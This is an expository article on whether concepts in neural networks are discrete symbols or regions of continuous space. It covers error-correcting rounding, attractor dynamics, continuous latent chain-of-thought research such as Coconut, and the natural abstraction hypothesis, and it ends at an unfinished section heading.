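# Discrete symbols and continuous concept spaces as descriptions of what learned systems represent

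## What it means for a representation to be discrete or continuous

In cognitive science and artificial intelligence, a representation is an internal state of a system that carries information about something else, such as a word, an object or a rule of grammar. Researchers describe representations in two main ways. The older uses discrete symbols, like the letters in an algebraic formula, and rules for combining them. The newer uses lists of numbers that can vary by small amounts. Artificial neural networks, which underlie today's language models, compute with lists of numbers, yet they handle grammar, logic and computer code, which scholars describe with symbols. Symbolic descriptions of grammar go back to Pāṇini, around 500 BCE, and those of logic to Aristotle, around 350 BCE. Researchers still dispute whether the concepts inside such a network are separate symbols or regions of a continuous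 space, partly because they use the word "discrete" to mean several different things.

### One sentence in two formats

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) opens with a picture that shows one sentence both as a simplified syntax tree, a branching diagram of which words belong together, and as a list of about fifty numbers, beginning 0.15164, 0.30177, −0.016763. A tree for the sentence "cats chase dogs", for example, has one branch for the subject, "cats", and another for the predicate, "chase dogs", which splits again into verb and object. The word "cats" has an identifiable place in the tree. A list of numbers usually has no such place, though it must hold the information somehow if the network is to treat "cats chase dogs" differently from "dogs chase cats".

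A neural network consists of simple units with weighted connections between them. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a transformed version of the total, called its activation value. An *activation vector* is the list of these values at one layer while the network processes an input. If the layer has *n* units, their values *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ specify a point in an *n*-dimensional space. Language models use a type of network called a transformer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines each transformer layer as a function that takes one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) and returns the same number of new vectors. The weights stay fixed after training and determine which activation vectors can arise. *Are Cognitive Representations Propositional, Analog, or Something Else?* (Popov, 2026) compares the weights to the grammar of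 a language and the activations to the sentences someone is currently speaking.

A *symbol* is a token whose identity alone matters to the operations on it. An A in pencil and an A in neon tubing are interchangeable in a formula. Popov points out that if 23, 24 and 99 are symbols, 23 is no closer to 24 than to 99 unless someone adds a rule for computing distances. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, lists four uses of the word, some of them looser: any representation at all, a representation whose meaning is arbitrary (as with most words), a representation tied to no particular sense such as sight or hearing, and a digitally encoded representation. The definition here is close to the digital one. Piccinini defines a digit as a state that belongs to one of finitely many types, which the system can reliably tell apart, and that can stand in a definite order with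 other digits.

A *concept* is whatever a system uses to treat many different inputs as the same for some purpose. This definition does not specify a format. A network that sorts animals into birds and non-birds must represent the two groups differently, but the difference may be a pattern across many units rather than a single unit for "bird".

A representation has *compositional structure* when the meaning of the whole depends on its parts and how they are arranged. *Neurocompositional computing* (Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "unlockable", which describes something nobody can lock when bracketed as [un [lock able]] and something somebody can unlock when bracketed as [[un lock] able]. The paper also uses "lock" to compare symbolic programs with neural networks. A symbolic program with entries for "lock" and "-able" can handle "lockable" without further learning,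 but it can't use its entry for "lock" to infer anything about "fasten", which is a separate symbol. A standard neural network learns nearby vectors for "lock" and "fasten" because they occur in similar contexts, so what it learns about one carries over to the other, but it may fail to handle "lockable". Researchers have argued since 1988 about whether vectors can represent arrangements as well as similarities.

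### Four questions in one word

To call a representation discrete may be to answer yes to any of these questions:

- (a) Can its state take only separate values? A light switch has two positions, while an old-fashioned dimmer has a continuous range.
- (b) Does a category have a sharp boundary? "Even number" does. "Tall" does not.
- (c) Are the available concepts isolated from one another, or do they form a continuous family? Between "warmer than 20 degrees" and "warmer than 21 degrees" lies "warmer than 20.5 degrees", and so on without end. Between "even" and "odd" there is nothing of the kind.
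- (d) Do the operations depend only on a symbol's identity? A dictionary program finds the same entry for a word in any typeface. A dimmer responds to how far someone turns it.

Even a mechanical thermostat has a mix of discrete and continuous features. Its metal strip can bend to any position in a range, so the answer to (a) is no. The heating comes on at a definite point, so "too cold" has a sharp boundary and the answer to (b) is yes. The owner can move that point by any amount, however small, so "too cold" belongs to a continuous family and the answer to (c) is no. The answer to (d) is also no, because the strip works by how much it bends. The answers to (a) and (b) are reversed for a program that rates the darkness of each pixel in a greyscale photograph on a sliding scale. Each pixel has one of 256 separate levels, but "dark" has no sharp boundary.

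Brains seem to be more like the thermostat in this respect. Animals often perceive and act in sharp categories even when the underlying range is continuous. People, for example, walk, jog or run, and spend little time on gaits in between. Piccinini holds that the underlying neural states are still typically graded, and that digital encoding therefore requires much more than sharp categories. If he is right, a sharp shift in behaviour is evidence about (b) but little evidence about (a) or (d). Conversely, he argues that language does not need digits, since cursive handwriting conveys English perfectly well.

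Smolensky's *Cognition*, an essay for a volume on Alan Turing, uses a picture that distinguishes (a) from (c). The possible activation vectors of a network form a flat plane, and flags mark some of its points, each with a string of symbols on it, such as *b*, *ab* or *aab*. The plane is continuous, but the flagged points are isolated, and a point halfway between two flags stands for no string. For a significant class of functions over strings, such as the one that puts an *a* in front of any string, a linear transformation of the space (each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones) moves every flagged point to the correct one. The network therefore computes a function over symbols, and the description of that function in terms of symbols is exact, but the process that computes it is arithmetic on coordinates and follows no rule about *a* or *b*. For recursive functions over strings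 of unlimited length, the space needs infinitely many dimensions.

The table compares these cases with ordinary algebra, where a rule such as "replace *w* by (*x*+*u*)" turns *w*=*z* into (*x*+*u*)=*z* and every answer is yes.

| System | (a) Separate states | (b) Sharp boundary | (c) Isolated concepts | (d) Identity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra by rewriting rules | yes | yes | yes | yes |
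| Mechanical thermostat, "too cold" | no | yes | no | no |
| 256-level pixels, "dark" | yes | no | no | no |
| Smolensky's flags in a plane | no | yes | yes | no |

"Analog" is no substitute for any of these answers. Analog computers of the last century used one physical quantity to represent another. To find how a weight on a spring moves, an engineer wired up a circuit that obeyed the same equation and read the weight's position as a voltage. Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, argues that this way of representing quantities made the machines analog. People usually take "analog" to mean "continuous" because of such machines, but Maley shows that engineers also built abrupt elements into them, for example to imitate a gear that stays still until the slack in the mechanism runs out.

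### Why the hardware does not settle the matter

Looking at the hardware is enough to answer question (a), but not all four questions. Almost every neural network today runs on digital chips, so it is discrete on (a). A digital chip stores each "real" number in a finite number of bits, which theorists call the precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that researchers widely regard arbitrary real precision as unrealistic in practice. With 16 bits, an activation can take at most 65,536 values, so a layer of 1,000 units has at most 2 to the power 16,000 states, a number with more than 4,800 digits.

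A bit is discrete, but inside the chip it is a voltage, which varies continuously. Older 5-volt logic chips of the common TTL family, for instance, read anything below 0.8 volts as 0 and anything above 2 volts as 1. Designers impose this division on the physics, and it keeps small errors from building up. So the network's numbers look continuous to the programmer, are discrete in memory, and rest on continuous voltages in the transistors, but none of this determines whether the network represents the concept "cat" discretely or continuously.

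In Smolensky's example, a symbolic theory of the mind treats COFFEE as a symbol that appears in statements relating it to other concepts. The theory he prefers treats COFFEE as a whole activation vector, and changing the numbers in it can produce the vector for SCONE. A digital computer can simulate such a network to any desired precision. The simulation runs entirely on symbols, but they refer to things like "the fifth activation value", and none of them stands for CREAM. The simulation is therefore discrete at the level of bits but may not be discrete at the level of concepts.

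Each question therefore needs a level of description. Smolensky (2012), in *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, distinguishes three. At the symbolic level, a mental state is a structure of symbols, such as a tree, and thinking is a function from structures to structures. At the vectorial level, the same state is a point in a vector space, where distances and linear transformations are defined. At the neural level, the space is given one axis for each unit, and the point becomes a list of activation values. The vectorial level links the other two. One theorem in the paper equates the dissimilarity of two symbol structures, measured by their parts and the relations among them, with the distance between their vectors. Smolensky's 1988 paper, *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, had already placed his network models between symbolic models and models of actual neurons.

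Talk of levels can hide real disagreements, including one about how far down the symbolic description holds. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, use symbols mainly to describe the problem that a mind or a network has to solve, and neural networks to explain how it is solved. McCoy and colleagues use symbols to describe the process as well. They think the vectors themselves have symbolic structure, though only approximately, which makes the answer to (d) a matter of degree.

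Hardware also matters more to Piccinini, who argues that a system can process a given kind of representation only if it has components suited to it. If neurons cannot encode digits, then a theory of thought that needs digits faces a serious problem. The argument has less force for artificial networks, because their chips could run a symbolic program as easily as a neural one. We therefore can't tell from the digits in the hardware whether a network's representations are discrete or continuous.

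### Automata, Turing machines and circuits

Theories of computation leave out most of the physical detail of machines. Smolensky defines a computational architecture by its basic operations, the type of data they work on, and the ways of combining the operations into longer processes. In discrete architectures, the data are strings of symbols. Three such architectures recur throughout the study of neural networks.

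A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed, finite number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and the current state and the symbol determine the next state. A machine that checks whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s needs two states, Even and Odd, because it only has to track whether the count so far is even. It starts in Even, switches state at every 1 and stays put at every 0. On the string 011010 it passes through Even, Odd, Even, Even, Odd, Odd, and it rejects the string because it ends in Odd. The University of Illinois' *Finite-State Machines* (2025) traces the modern form of the theory to a 1959 paper by Michael Rabin and Dana Scott. The sets of strings that finite automata can recognize are called the regular languages. The set of strings with properly matched brackets is not regular, because the machine would need a new state for every possible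 number of open brackets.

A *Turing machine*, which Alan Turing described in 1936, adds an unlimited memory. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite control that works much like an automaton. At each step, the control state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves and the next state. For the even-number task, the machine can run the two-state machine above without changing the tape. For brackets, it can go back and forth along the tape, crossing off matched pairs until none remain.

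Kolaitis and Sengupta define a *circuit* as a network of gates without loops. It has no states and no steps in time. The first gates hold the input bits, each later gate computes a simple function such as AND, OR or NOT of the gates that feed into it, and the last gate gives the answer. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. To check whether eight bits contain an even number of 1s, a circuit can compare them in pairs using four copies of a sub-circuit that computes (*x* AND NOT *y*) OR (NOT *x* AND *y*), which is 1 when the two bits differ. Two more copies compare the four results in pairs, another compares the remaining two, and a NOT gate turns the final bit into the answer. This takes seven copies of the sub-circuit, arranged in three layers. A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a general solution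 is a family of circuits, one for each length. Transformers have a fixed number of layers that work on all positions in parallel, so it is natural to compare them with circuits of bounded depth.

Michael Sipser's textbook, in a passage quoted in Princeton University's *Theory of Computation* notes, lists the questions a theory of such machines should answer: what computers can and cannot compute, how quickly, with how much memory, and on which type of model. Turing's best-known answer to the first question is that no general method decides, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever halt. The choice of model affects the resources a task needs more than it affects whether the task is possible. An automaton needs only two states to check whether a string contains an even number of 1s, but Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Sipser showed in 1984 that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot do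 this if their depth stays fixed and their size grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

The theory should also give results that do not depend on the details of one machine. The discrete theory does this well for the question of what is computable. Turing machines, Alonzo Church's lambda calculus and logic programming look very different, but *Physical Computing* (2022) counts them among the models that are effectively equivalent. Theories of computation over the real numbers have no single standard of this kind. Discreteness in sense (d) helps explain the difference. If an operation depends only on which symbol is present, then paper, relays and silicon can all carry it out, and a theorem about one holds for the others.

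## How rounding to fixed states protects a concept from drift

A symbol also survives copying better than a picture does. If someone copies a drawing by hand and then copies the copy, the errors of each round add to those of earlier rounds, and after enough rounds the drawing looks quite different. A page of text holds up much longer. The handwriting changes every time, but each copyist reads a crooked A as an A and writes a fresh one, so the crookedness goes no further. Several authors see in this a reason why a system that has to keep a concept for a long time would represent it discretely. Their argument runs as follows:

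1. To keep a concept, or to pass it from one part to another, a system must copy or update its internal state many times.
2. Every copy or update adds a small error.
3. If nothing removes the errors, they accumulate, and in the end the state is closer to one with a different meaning.
4. If the system permits only certain well-separated states, and moves to the nearest of them after every step, it removes each error smaller than half the distance between neighbouring states before the next error arrives.

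The argument mainly concerns question (c) above. It gives a reason for concepts to be separated by gaps even if the medium they occupy is continuous.

### How fast errors add up

Suppose a system stores the number 3 and each step adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, so about two in three errors are smaller than 0.1. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the typical total error grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching 0.1 × √100 = 1.0 after 100 steps. Rounding to the nearest whole number at that point would recover 3 in only 38% of runs.

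If the system instead rounds to the nearest whole number after every step, it gets a wrong number only when an error is larger than 0.5. That is five standard deviations, and the probability of such an error is about 6 in 10 million. The chance of at least one in 100 steps is about 1 in 17,000. The system has to round often, though. If it rounds only after every fourth step, the errors between roundings accumulate to a typical size of 0.2, and the chance of at least one wrong number in 100 steps rises to 27%.

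| Noise per step | Typical drift after 100 steps without rounding | Chance of a wrong number at each rounded step | Chance of at least one in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.00006% | 0.006% |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.09% | 8% |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 1.2% | 71% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 4.6% | 99% |

Rounding works almost perfectly up to a certain level of noise and fails soon after it. According to the blog post *Increasingly bizarre typos?*, a fairly small amount of error correction is almost as good as an infinite amount. In the example, reducing the noise from 0.1 to 0.08 is enough to lower the chance of any error in a million steps to about 1 in 2,400. Rounding also corrects errors that all point the same way. If every step adds exactly 0.1, the unrounded value is off by 10 after 100 steps, while the rounded value stays at 3.

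Rounding protects a value from drift but erases any detail finer than the grid. A value of 3.4 becomes 3, and no later step can recover the 0.4. For values spread evenly between whole numbers, the typical error is 0.29. Noise of 0.1 per step takes about eight steps to produce an error that large, so over fewer steps the unrounded value is more accurate. Rounding can also move a value near a border to the wrong state. With the same noise, a value of 3.45 becomes 4 in 31% of cases, and later rounding keeps it at 4 as reliably as it would have kept it at 3.

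Words also lose detail. Cartuyvels, Spinks and Moens (2021), in *Discrete and continuous representations and processing in deep learning*, give the example of a dog whose fur is described as either brown or white, while a number in a vector can stand for any shade in between. They think a finite vocabulary helps people recover a garbled message, and they argue that an intelligent system needs both discrete and continuous representations.

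### From calculating machines to concepts

The mathematician John von Neumann made an early form of this argument about calculating machines in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He pointed out that when an analog machine multiplies two numbers, it produces their product plus a small unknown quantity, the noise of the mechanism. Engineers of the time could easily hold this noise to one part in a thousand, but they could reach one part in 100,000 only with great difficulty and could not reach one part in a million. A digital machine needs only one more decimal place for each tenfold gain in precision.

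Digital parts fail too. *Von Neumann's critique of automata theory and logic* reproduces a passage in which von Neumann asks for a theory of logic that considers the length of a chain of operations and gives each operation a small chance of failing. By 1956 he had shown how to build gates with low error rates from gates with higher ones, an early theorem on noisy machines.

In 1981, the philosopher John Haugeland used reliable copying to define what makes a device digital. In his account, a device is digital if its procedures for writing and reading its states can succeed completely, not just to a high degree. A carpenter can't cut a board exactly six feet long but can cut one that is within an inch of six feet. Similarly, nobody can reproduce the exact shape of a particular A, but anyone who can write can produce something that counts as an A. Marks on paper are therefore digital only relative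 to a way of reading and writing them. The same page is digital for a typist, who only has to reproduce the letters, but not for a forger, who has to match their exact shapes.

Fred Dretske applied the distinction to concepts in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), though he defined it differently. In his definition, a signal carries a fact in digital form if it carries no more specific information about the same thing. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries the fact this way, but a photograph of the cup also shows how full the cup is and how dark the coffee is. Dretske held that perception is like the photograph, and that we form a concept by learning to extract one fact and discard the rest. Someone with the concept of coffee can respond in the same way to a full cup and a half-empty one. Losing detail is therefore essential to having a concept in Dretske's theory, whereas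 in the error-correction argument it is a drawback accepted for the sake of stability.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, applies the argument more widely, suggesting that error correction may be the main reason computers, DNA and neural spikes use discrete encodings. He regards the latter two as the most complicated information-processing systems in biology. A cell copying DNA selects one of four bases at each position, and a poor match never produces a base halfway between two others. Ngo compares this with countries' attempts to have sharp borders. He thinks one reason for them is that a sharp line lets everyone agree on when to resist an invader, who could move gradually across a fuzzy one. The comparison covers only part of rounding. A border provides a sharp boundary, as in question (b), but it does not push anybody back, whereas a stored value stays put only if something returns it to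 the middle of its region after each disturbance.

One reader of Ngo's argument extended it to concepts in general. On this view, a good way to divide up the world rarely forces a system to go back to the raw sense data to work out a category again. This leaves open whether such divisions exist.

Another reader questioned the example of neural spikes. A neuron either fires or does not, but the frequency of its spikes also carries information, and frequency varies continuously. The reader thought it would be a bit strange for biology to achieve a discrete encoding and then immediately build a continuous signal from it. Ngo had wondered whether brain waves also make the timing of spikes discrete, but he said he knew too little about them to argue for it. The neuroscientist Tianming Yang (2026) supports the objection in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*. Yang holds that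 graded averages over time and over many neurons carry the information for perception and movement, and he treats the all-or-none spike there as a biological detail. He assigns planning, language and logic to a second system that works with discrete symbols.

A nerve fibre regenerates each spike at full size along its length, so the spike doesn't fade on its way from the toe to the spine. Regenerating the spike corrects errors in its size, but not in the number of spikes. If the brain encodes the strength of a touch as a number of spikes per second, an error of a few spikes therefore remains. Similarly, a digital chip preserves every activation value in an artificial network to the last bit, including any value that the network computed slightly wrong.

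### Saturating units and attractors

A network therefore has to correct the activation values themselves to protect a concept, and it can do so without an instruction to round. For example, a single unit can double its previous output and apply the function tanh, which keeps every result between −1 and 1. Its activation *x* then changes to tanh(2*x*) at each step. Starting at 0.30, it moves to 0.54, 0.79, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.96, where it stays. Every other positive starting value also leads to 0.96, and every negative one leads to −0.96. These two values are *attractors*, which are states that nearby states move towards. The starting values that lead to an attractor form its basin.

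Near either attractor, one step shrinks a small error to about a sixth of its size. With noise of 0.1 per step, the activation therefore stays within about 0.1 of the attractor, unless a rare large error carries it past zero. A unit that kept its last value would drift, as worked out above.

A network of many such units can have many attractors, each a pattern of activity across all the units. *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) describes how the dynamics of a discrete attractor network lower a quantity called energy until the state reaches a nearby minimum, which lets the network recover a clean memory from a noisy input. In a continuous attractor network, the stable states form a smooth line or surface. The network corrects errors that push its state off that line or surface, but not errors along it. If it stores the direction in which an animal's head is pointing, it can represent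 any angle but will slowly lose track of the exact one. According to the paper, brains probably use something in between that is fairly reliable but can still change quickly.

*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) reports that attractors occur naturally in recurrent networks (networks whose outputs feed back into them), especially if the connection between any two units has the same weight in both directions. A recurrent network can have a separate attractor for each interpretation of an ambiguous picture.

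*Rate-Coding Bundle Memory* (2026) presents a model of the brain made entirely of continuous differential equations and graded firing rates. The model carries out controlled read and write operations like a symbolic computer. Its memories are bundles of features. When it receives one feature of a stored bundle, it settles into the attractor for the whole bundle and so retrieves the other features. If no attractor fits the features it receives, it forms a new one. The model therefore stores items that are discrete in sense (c), although its firing rates are continuous, as the reader who objected to Ngo said.

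Nam, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023) tried to get a network to find its own set of symbols. In *Discrete, compositional, and symbolic representations through attractor dynamics*, they criticise existing models for imposing discreteness by design, for example by rounding every vector to an entry in a fixed list. In their model, a state moves through a continuous space under partly random dynamics that the network learns from unlabelled data. They tested it on synthetic points arranged in a grid of clusters and on dSprites, a set of simple shape images. The dynamics divided the space into separate basins, and the attractors corresponded to short sequences of symbols that reflected the structure of the data. However, the training procedure still used an explicit component to turn states into symbols, so the discreteness was not entirely spontaneous.

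Ordinary training may also favour self-correcting solutions to some extent. *Simple versus Short* examines a measure of complexity from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that some researchers use to explain which solutions networks learn. In one mathematical setting, the measure includes a bias towards programs that correct errors while they run, but this does not establish that large networks round their concepts.

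### Choosing a token as a rounding step

Language models perform a kind of rounding whenever they produce text, including when they write out the intermediate steps of solving a problem, called a chain of thought. For each token, the network computes a final activation vector, converts it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and selects one. The next input is the selected token's *embedding*, a vector that is the same every time the token occurs. Any final vectors that lead to the same choice therefore produce the same next input.

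An essay called *The case against continuous chain of thought neuralese* compares this rounding to a digital telephone line, where each relay station decides which signal it has received and sends out a clean copy. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in raw vectors.) Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 conveys only about 17 bits, far less than a vector of several thousand numbers could hold. The essay defends this loss because its author expects every vector to be slightly wrong, given imperfect training and finite computation, and thinks that a later step cannot separate the error from the rest of the vector. In a chain of tokens, small errors disappear, and a large one shows up as a wrong token, which the model can find and revise. The essay concedes that current vocabularies introduce their own errors, for instance by splitting numbers into arbitrary pieces.

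A commenter asked why, if this is right, rounding the activations halfway through the network would not also help. The author replied that errors stay small within a single pass because it has a fixed number of layers, and become a serious problem only when hundreds of passes feed into one another.

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) removed the rounding step. Their method, Coconut (from "chain of continuous thought"), feeds the final activation vector straight back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. They applied it to GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The model first learned from ordinary written solutions, then from solutions in which vectors replaced the first written step, then the first two, and so on. The vectors were trained only to help the model predict the remaining text, not to match the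 steps they replaced.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of problems. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems. ProntoQA and ProsQA consist of logic puzzles, and ProsQA requires more search.

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no steps | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Chain of tokens | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Chain of vectors (Coconut) | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |

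The vectors helped greatly with search but did worse than tokens at arithmetic. In *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) attribute both results to rounding. Rounding to a token keeps intermediate values exact, which arithmetic needs, but it also commits the model to one option when search benefits from keeping several open. The comparison is slightly uneven because on GSM8K the model generated about 25 tokens per problem with written steps and about 8 with Coconut.

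### How one vector can hold several paths

ProsQA questions use made-up words. In a typical one, Rex is a dax, all daxes are both wugs and zugs, and all wugs are blickets. The model has to work out whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. A chain of tokens may have to choose between wug and zug before it is clear which of them leads to an answer. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a chain of vectors can follow both. Let *u*ᵥ be the embedding of an item *v*, and let all the embeddings have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another. In the transformer that Zhu and colleagues construct, the vector after *c* steps is

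*t*_c = (1/√|*V*_c|) × the sum of *u*ᵥ over all *v* in *V*_c,

where *V*_c is the set of items that can be reached from the starting point in at most *c* steps and |*V*_c| is the number of items in it. In the example, *t*₀ is the embedding of Rex, and *t*₁ combines Rex and dax. The next vector, *t*₂, is half the sum of the embeddings of Rex, dax, wug and zug. Blicket enters at the third step and gorple never does, so a comparison of the final vector with the two candidates gives the right answer. Such a combination of several possibilities in one vector is a *superposition*.

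Two layers are enough. The first attaches to each statement the two items it connects. The second finds every statement whose first item is already in the vector and adds the second item. If no item is more than *D* links away, *D* steps suffice. In the best known result for chains of tokens, a transformer with a fixed number of layers needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of items. Zhu and colleagues have not proved that chains of tokens require this many steps, and leave that question to future work.

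Their construction includes a rounding step, because the second layer leaves small traces of items that do not belong in the vector and gives unequal weights to those that do. This step rotates the vector so that each item has its own axis, sets every coordinate below a threshold to 0 and every other coordinate to 1, and rotates the result back. With *n* items, a token can take *n* values, whereas this vector can represent any set of items and so has 2ⁿ possible states. These states are still isolated, like the flags in Smolensky's plane. The theorem therefore demonstrates the advantage of a much larger discrete code, but does not show that intermediate values are useful.

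In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a two-layer transformer trained from scratch with continuous vectors solved nearly all of a set of ProsQA problems. With tokens, the same transformer solved about 75%, and a twelve-layer one solved 83%. The vectors lay closer to the embeddings of reachable items than to those of unreachable ones, as the theory predicts. However, the vectors weighted the reachable items unevenly, with more weight on those at the edge of the search and most on those that led to the answer. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), by much the same group, analyses why training has this effect. During training, the strength with which the model follows individual links grows and then levels off, so several plausible paths keep comparable weights.

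Large pretrained models behave differently. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, compared three kinds of model. The first was an ordinary language model, QwQ-32B, run with Soft Thinking, a method that needs no training and feeds in the probability-weighted average of all token embeddings instead of a single token's embedding. These averages were already close to single tokens, with about as much spread as 1.2 equally likely tokens. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues replaced an average with the embedding of the most probable token, the activations hardly changed (their average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction).

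They also gave another pretrained model, Pythia-1B, evenly weighted averages of several random tokens. The model's predictions still narrowed sharply in the last layers. This narrowing was absent in a copy with random weights and grew gradually during pretraining. So training a network to predict the next token seems to teach it to round, even when the input lies between tokens.

For the second kind of model, they fine-tuned a pretrained one with Coconut, as Hao and colleagues had done. GPT-2 answered 99.0% of ProsQA questions correctly both with the vectors and without them. Across four models, removing the vectors lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The final answer was already the strongest candidate at the first vector, so the models had apparently found a shortcut that made the search unnecessary. This considerably weakens the earlier evidence from Coconut, whose high score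 on ProsQA had seemed to come from a search inside the vectors.

Only models trained from scratch used the vectors. Removing them from a two-layer model cut its accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%, and the vectors gave weight to both the correct next item and competing items. Width mattered more than depth, as a wide two-layer model reached 96% accuracy and a narrow twelve-layer model reached 72%, with about 15 million parameters each. This fits the theory, because a vector needs a separate direction for each item it might hold. Trained networks can therefore hold several paths in one vector, but so far the clear examples are small models that learned a single artificial task.

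### Whether errors build up in practice

Zou and colleagues give a formula for the drift. Let every step add random noise of standard deviation σ to each of the *d* numbers in a vector, and let *L* be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the difference between two vectors. After *M* steps, the expected squared error is

(1 − *L*^(2*M*)) / (1 − *L*²) × *d*σ².

Because *L* is a maximum, the formula is best read as an upper limit on the error. If *L* is 1, the fraction equals *M*, and the limit grows with the square root of the number of steps, as in the arithmetic above. If *L* is 1.1, the limit after 100 steps is about 30,000 times the typical error of one step. If *L* is 0.9, it never exceeds 2.3 times that error. Zou and colleagues conclude that errors accumulate even in stable networks, but for *L* below 1 the errors soon level off. In the tanh unit, for example, each step near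 an attractor shrinks a difference to a sixth of its size. Whether a chain of vectors drifts therefore depends on whether training produces a network that pulls its states back.

To measure the effect, Zou and colleagues added noise to GPT-2 while it solved GSM8K problems. With tokens, accuracy stayed flat up to a certain level of noise and then fell sharply, as it does for rounded numbers in the table above. With six continuous vectors, accuracy declined steadily from the smallest amounts of noise. The vectors withstood noise much better on ProsQA, which Zou and colleagues attribute to the fact that many slightly different vectors can lead to a valid answer on that task. The experiment of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues supports a simpler explanation, that a fine-tuned GPT-2 does not need its vectors on ProsQA and so loses little when noise corrupts them.

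*JEPA-Reasoner* (2025) also tested Coconut and found that noise hardly affected it. Accuracy fell only from 37.4% to 36.3% when the noise had a standard deviation of 15% of the largest activation value. The network may have corrected the errors, or the vectors may have contained little that noise could destroy. *CALR* (2026) illustrates the second possibility with a different system, which replaces written reasoning with continuous vectors. Its accuracy dropped from 43% to 1% when the researchers deleted the vectors or replaced them with random ones, but was still 42% when they substituted the vectors from another problem. The system needed vectors of roughly the right kind, but they held almost no information about the specific problem. A noise test is evidence about drift only if the experimenters have first checked that the vectors carry information the answer depends on.

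The source of the noise also matters. *CoLT* (2026) disturbed the input to a model that reasons about images, rather than the reasoning itself. The researchers blurred pictures, covered parts of them, misspelled words and deleted key information from the questions. Continuous reasoning lost less accuracy than written reasoning under all these conditions. The paper suggests that a chain of tokens passes an early misreading on to every later step. As with the value 3.45, rounding protects whatever it first settles on, even if that is wrong.

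These chains are also too short to test the argument properly. According to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), methods that reason in vectors typically use only around 10 of them, while written chains of thought can run to tens of thousands of tokens. In the arithmetic above, with noise at a tenth of the distance between states, rounding starts to help only after about eight steps. Weak or mixed results at this length are therefore compatible with either severe drift or no drift over a thousand steps.

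Some newer systems combine the two formats. VITAL, a method described in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026), lets a model reason mostly in vectors and occasionally write out a token. In a noise test on Llama-3.2-1B, VITAL lost less accuracy than Coconut. On arithmetic problems, numbers, where a small error matters most, made up a much larger share of the tokens it wrote than of those in a full written solution. Punctuation and words such as "the" and "of" made up a smaller share.

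## Whether the world picks out a separate set of concepts

Error correction gives a system a reason to leave gaps between its concepts, but it does not determine where the concepts go. Two systems could each round reliably to their own grid and share no concepts. A second argument for discreteness starts from the world that the systems learn about. If many parts of the world carry the same information, any learner that sees a few of those parts can pick it up, and different learners should end up with the same short list of summaries. Changing one of these summaries slightly would leave out something useful or include something useless. Like error correction, this argument bears on question (c), whether concepts are isolated or form continuous families.

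### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction is a summary that drops most of the detail about a system and keeps what matters for prediction. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he divides the hypothesis into three claims: many kinds of minds converge on roughly the same abstractions, humans mostly use these abstractions too, and the abstractions consist mostly of the information about one part of the world that is still relevant far away from it. For example, the jitter of one atom in a turning gear makes no predictable difference a metre away, but the speed of rotation affects everything the gear drives, and an observer can estimate that speed from any small patch of the metal.

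A result called the telephone theorem gives the third part some mathematical support. As information passes through a chain of layers, each one can lose information about the source but can't add any. The amount that survives therefore falls towards a limit, and after many layers only the information that the layers conserve almost perfectly is left.

Wentworth also argues from the way children learn words. A one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so there are 2 to the power 8,000,000 possible images, and a rule for recognizing apples can answer yes or no to each of them. Anyone who had to learn the rule purely from labelled examples would need about as many examples as there are images, but babies need only one or two. Wentworth concludes that they must have a small set of candidate concepts before they hear the word. One reader objected that the learner's design could explain most of this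 narrowing, since even a network with a trillion parameters can represent only a tiny fraction of the possible rules, whatever world it learns from. The argument therefore establishes that learners start with a small set of candidates, but not that the world determines which concepts are in it.

Convergence alone would not make concepts discrete in sense (c). Let ω be the speed of the gear and *T* its temperature. An observer could instead track a mixture such as ω^α × *T*^β, and smooth changes in α and β would give a continuous family of concepts, each keeping slightly different information. The hypothesis also requires that most learners track ω and *T* and hardly any track the mixtures. Three researchers who reviewed the theory in 2023 listed this as a separate claim. They added that natural abstractions need not be perfectly discrete, as long as they do not blend into one another.

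### Two conditions for a natural latent

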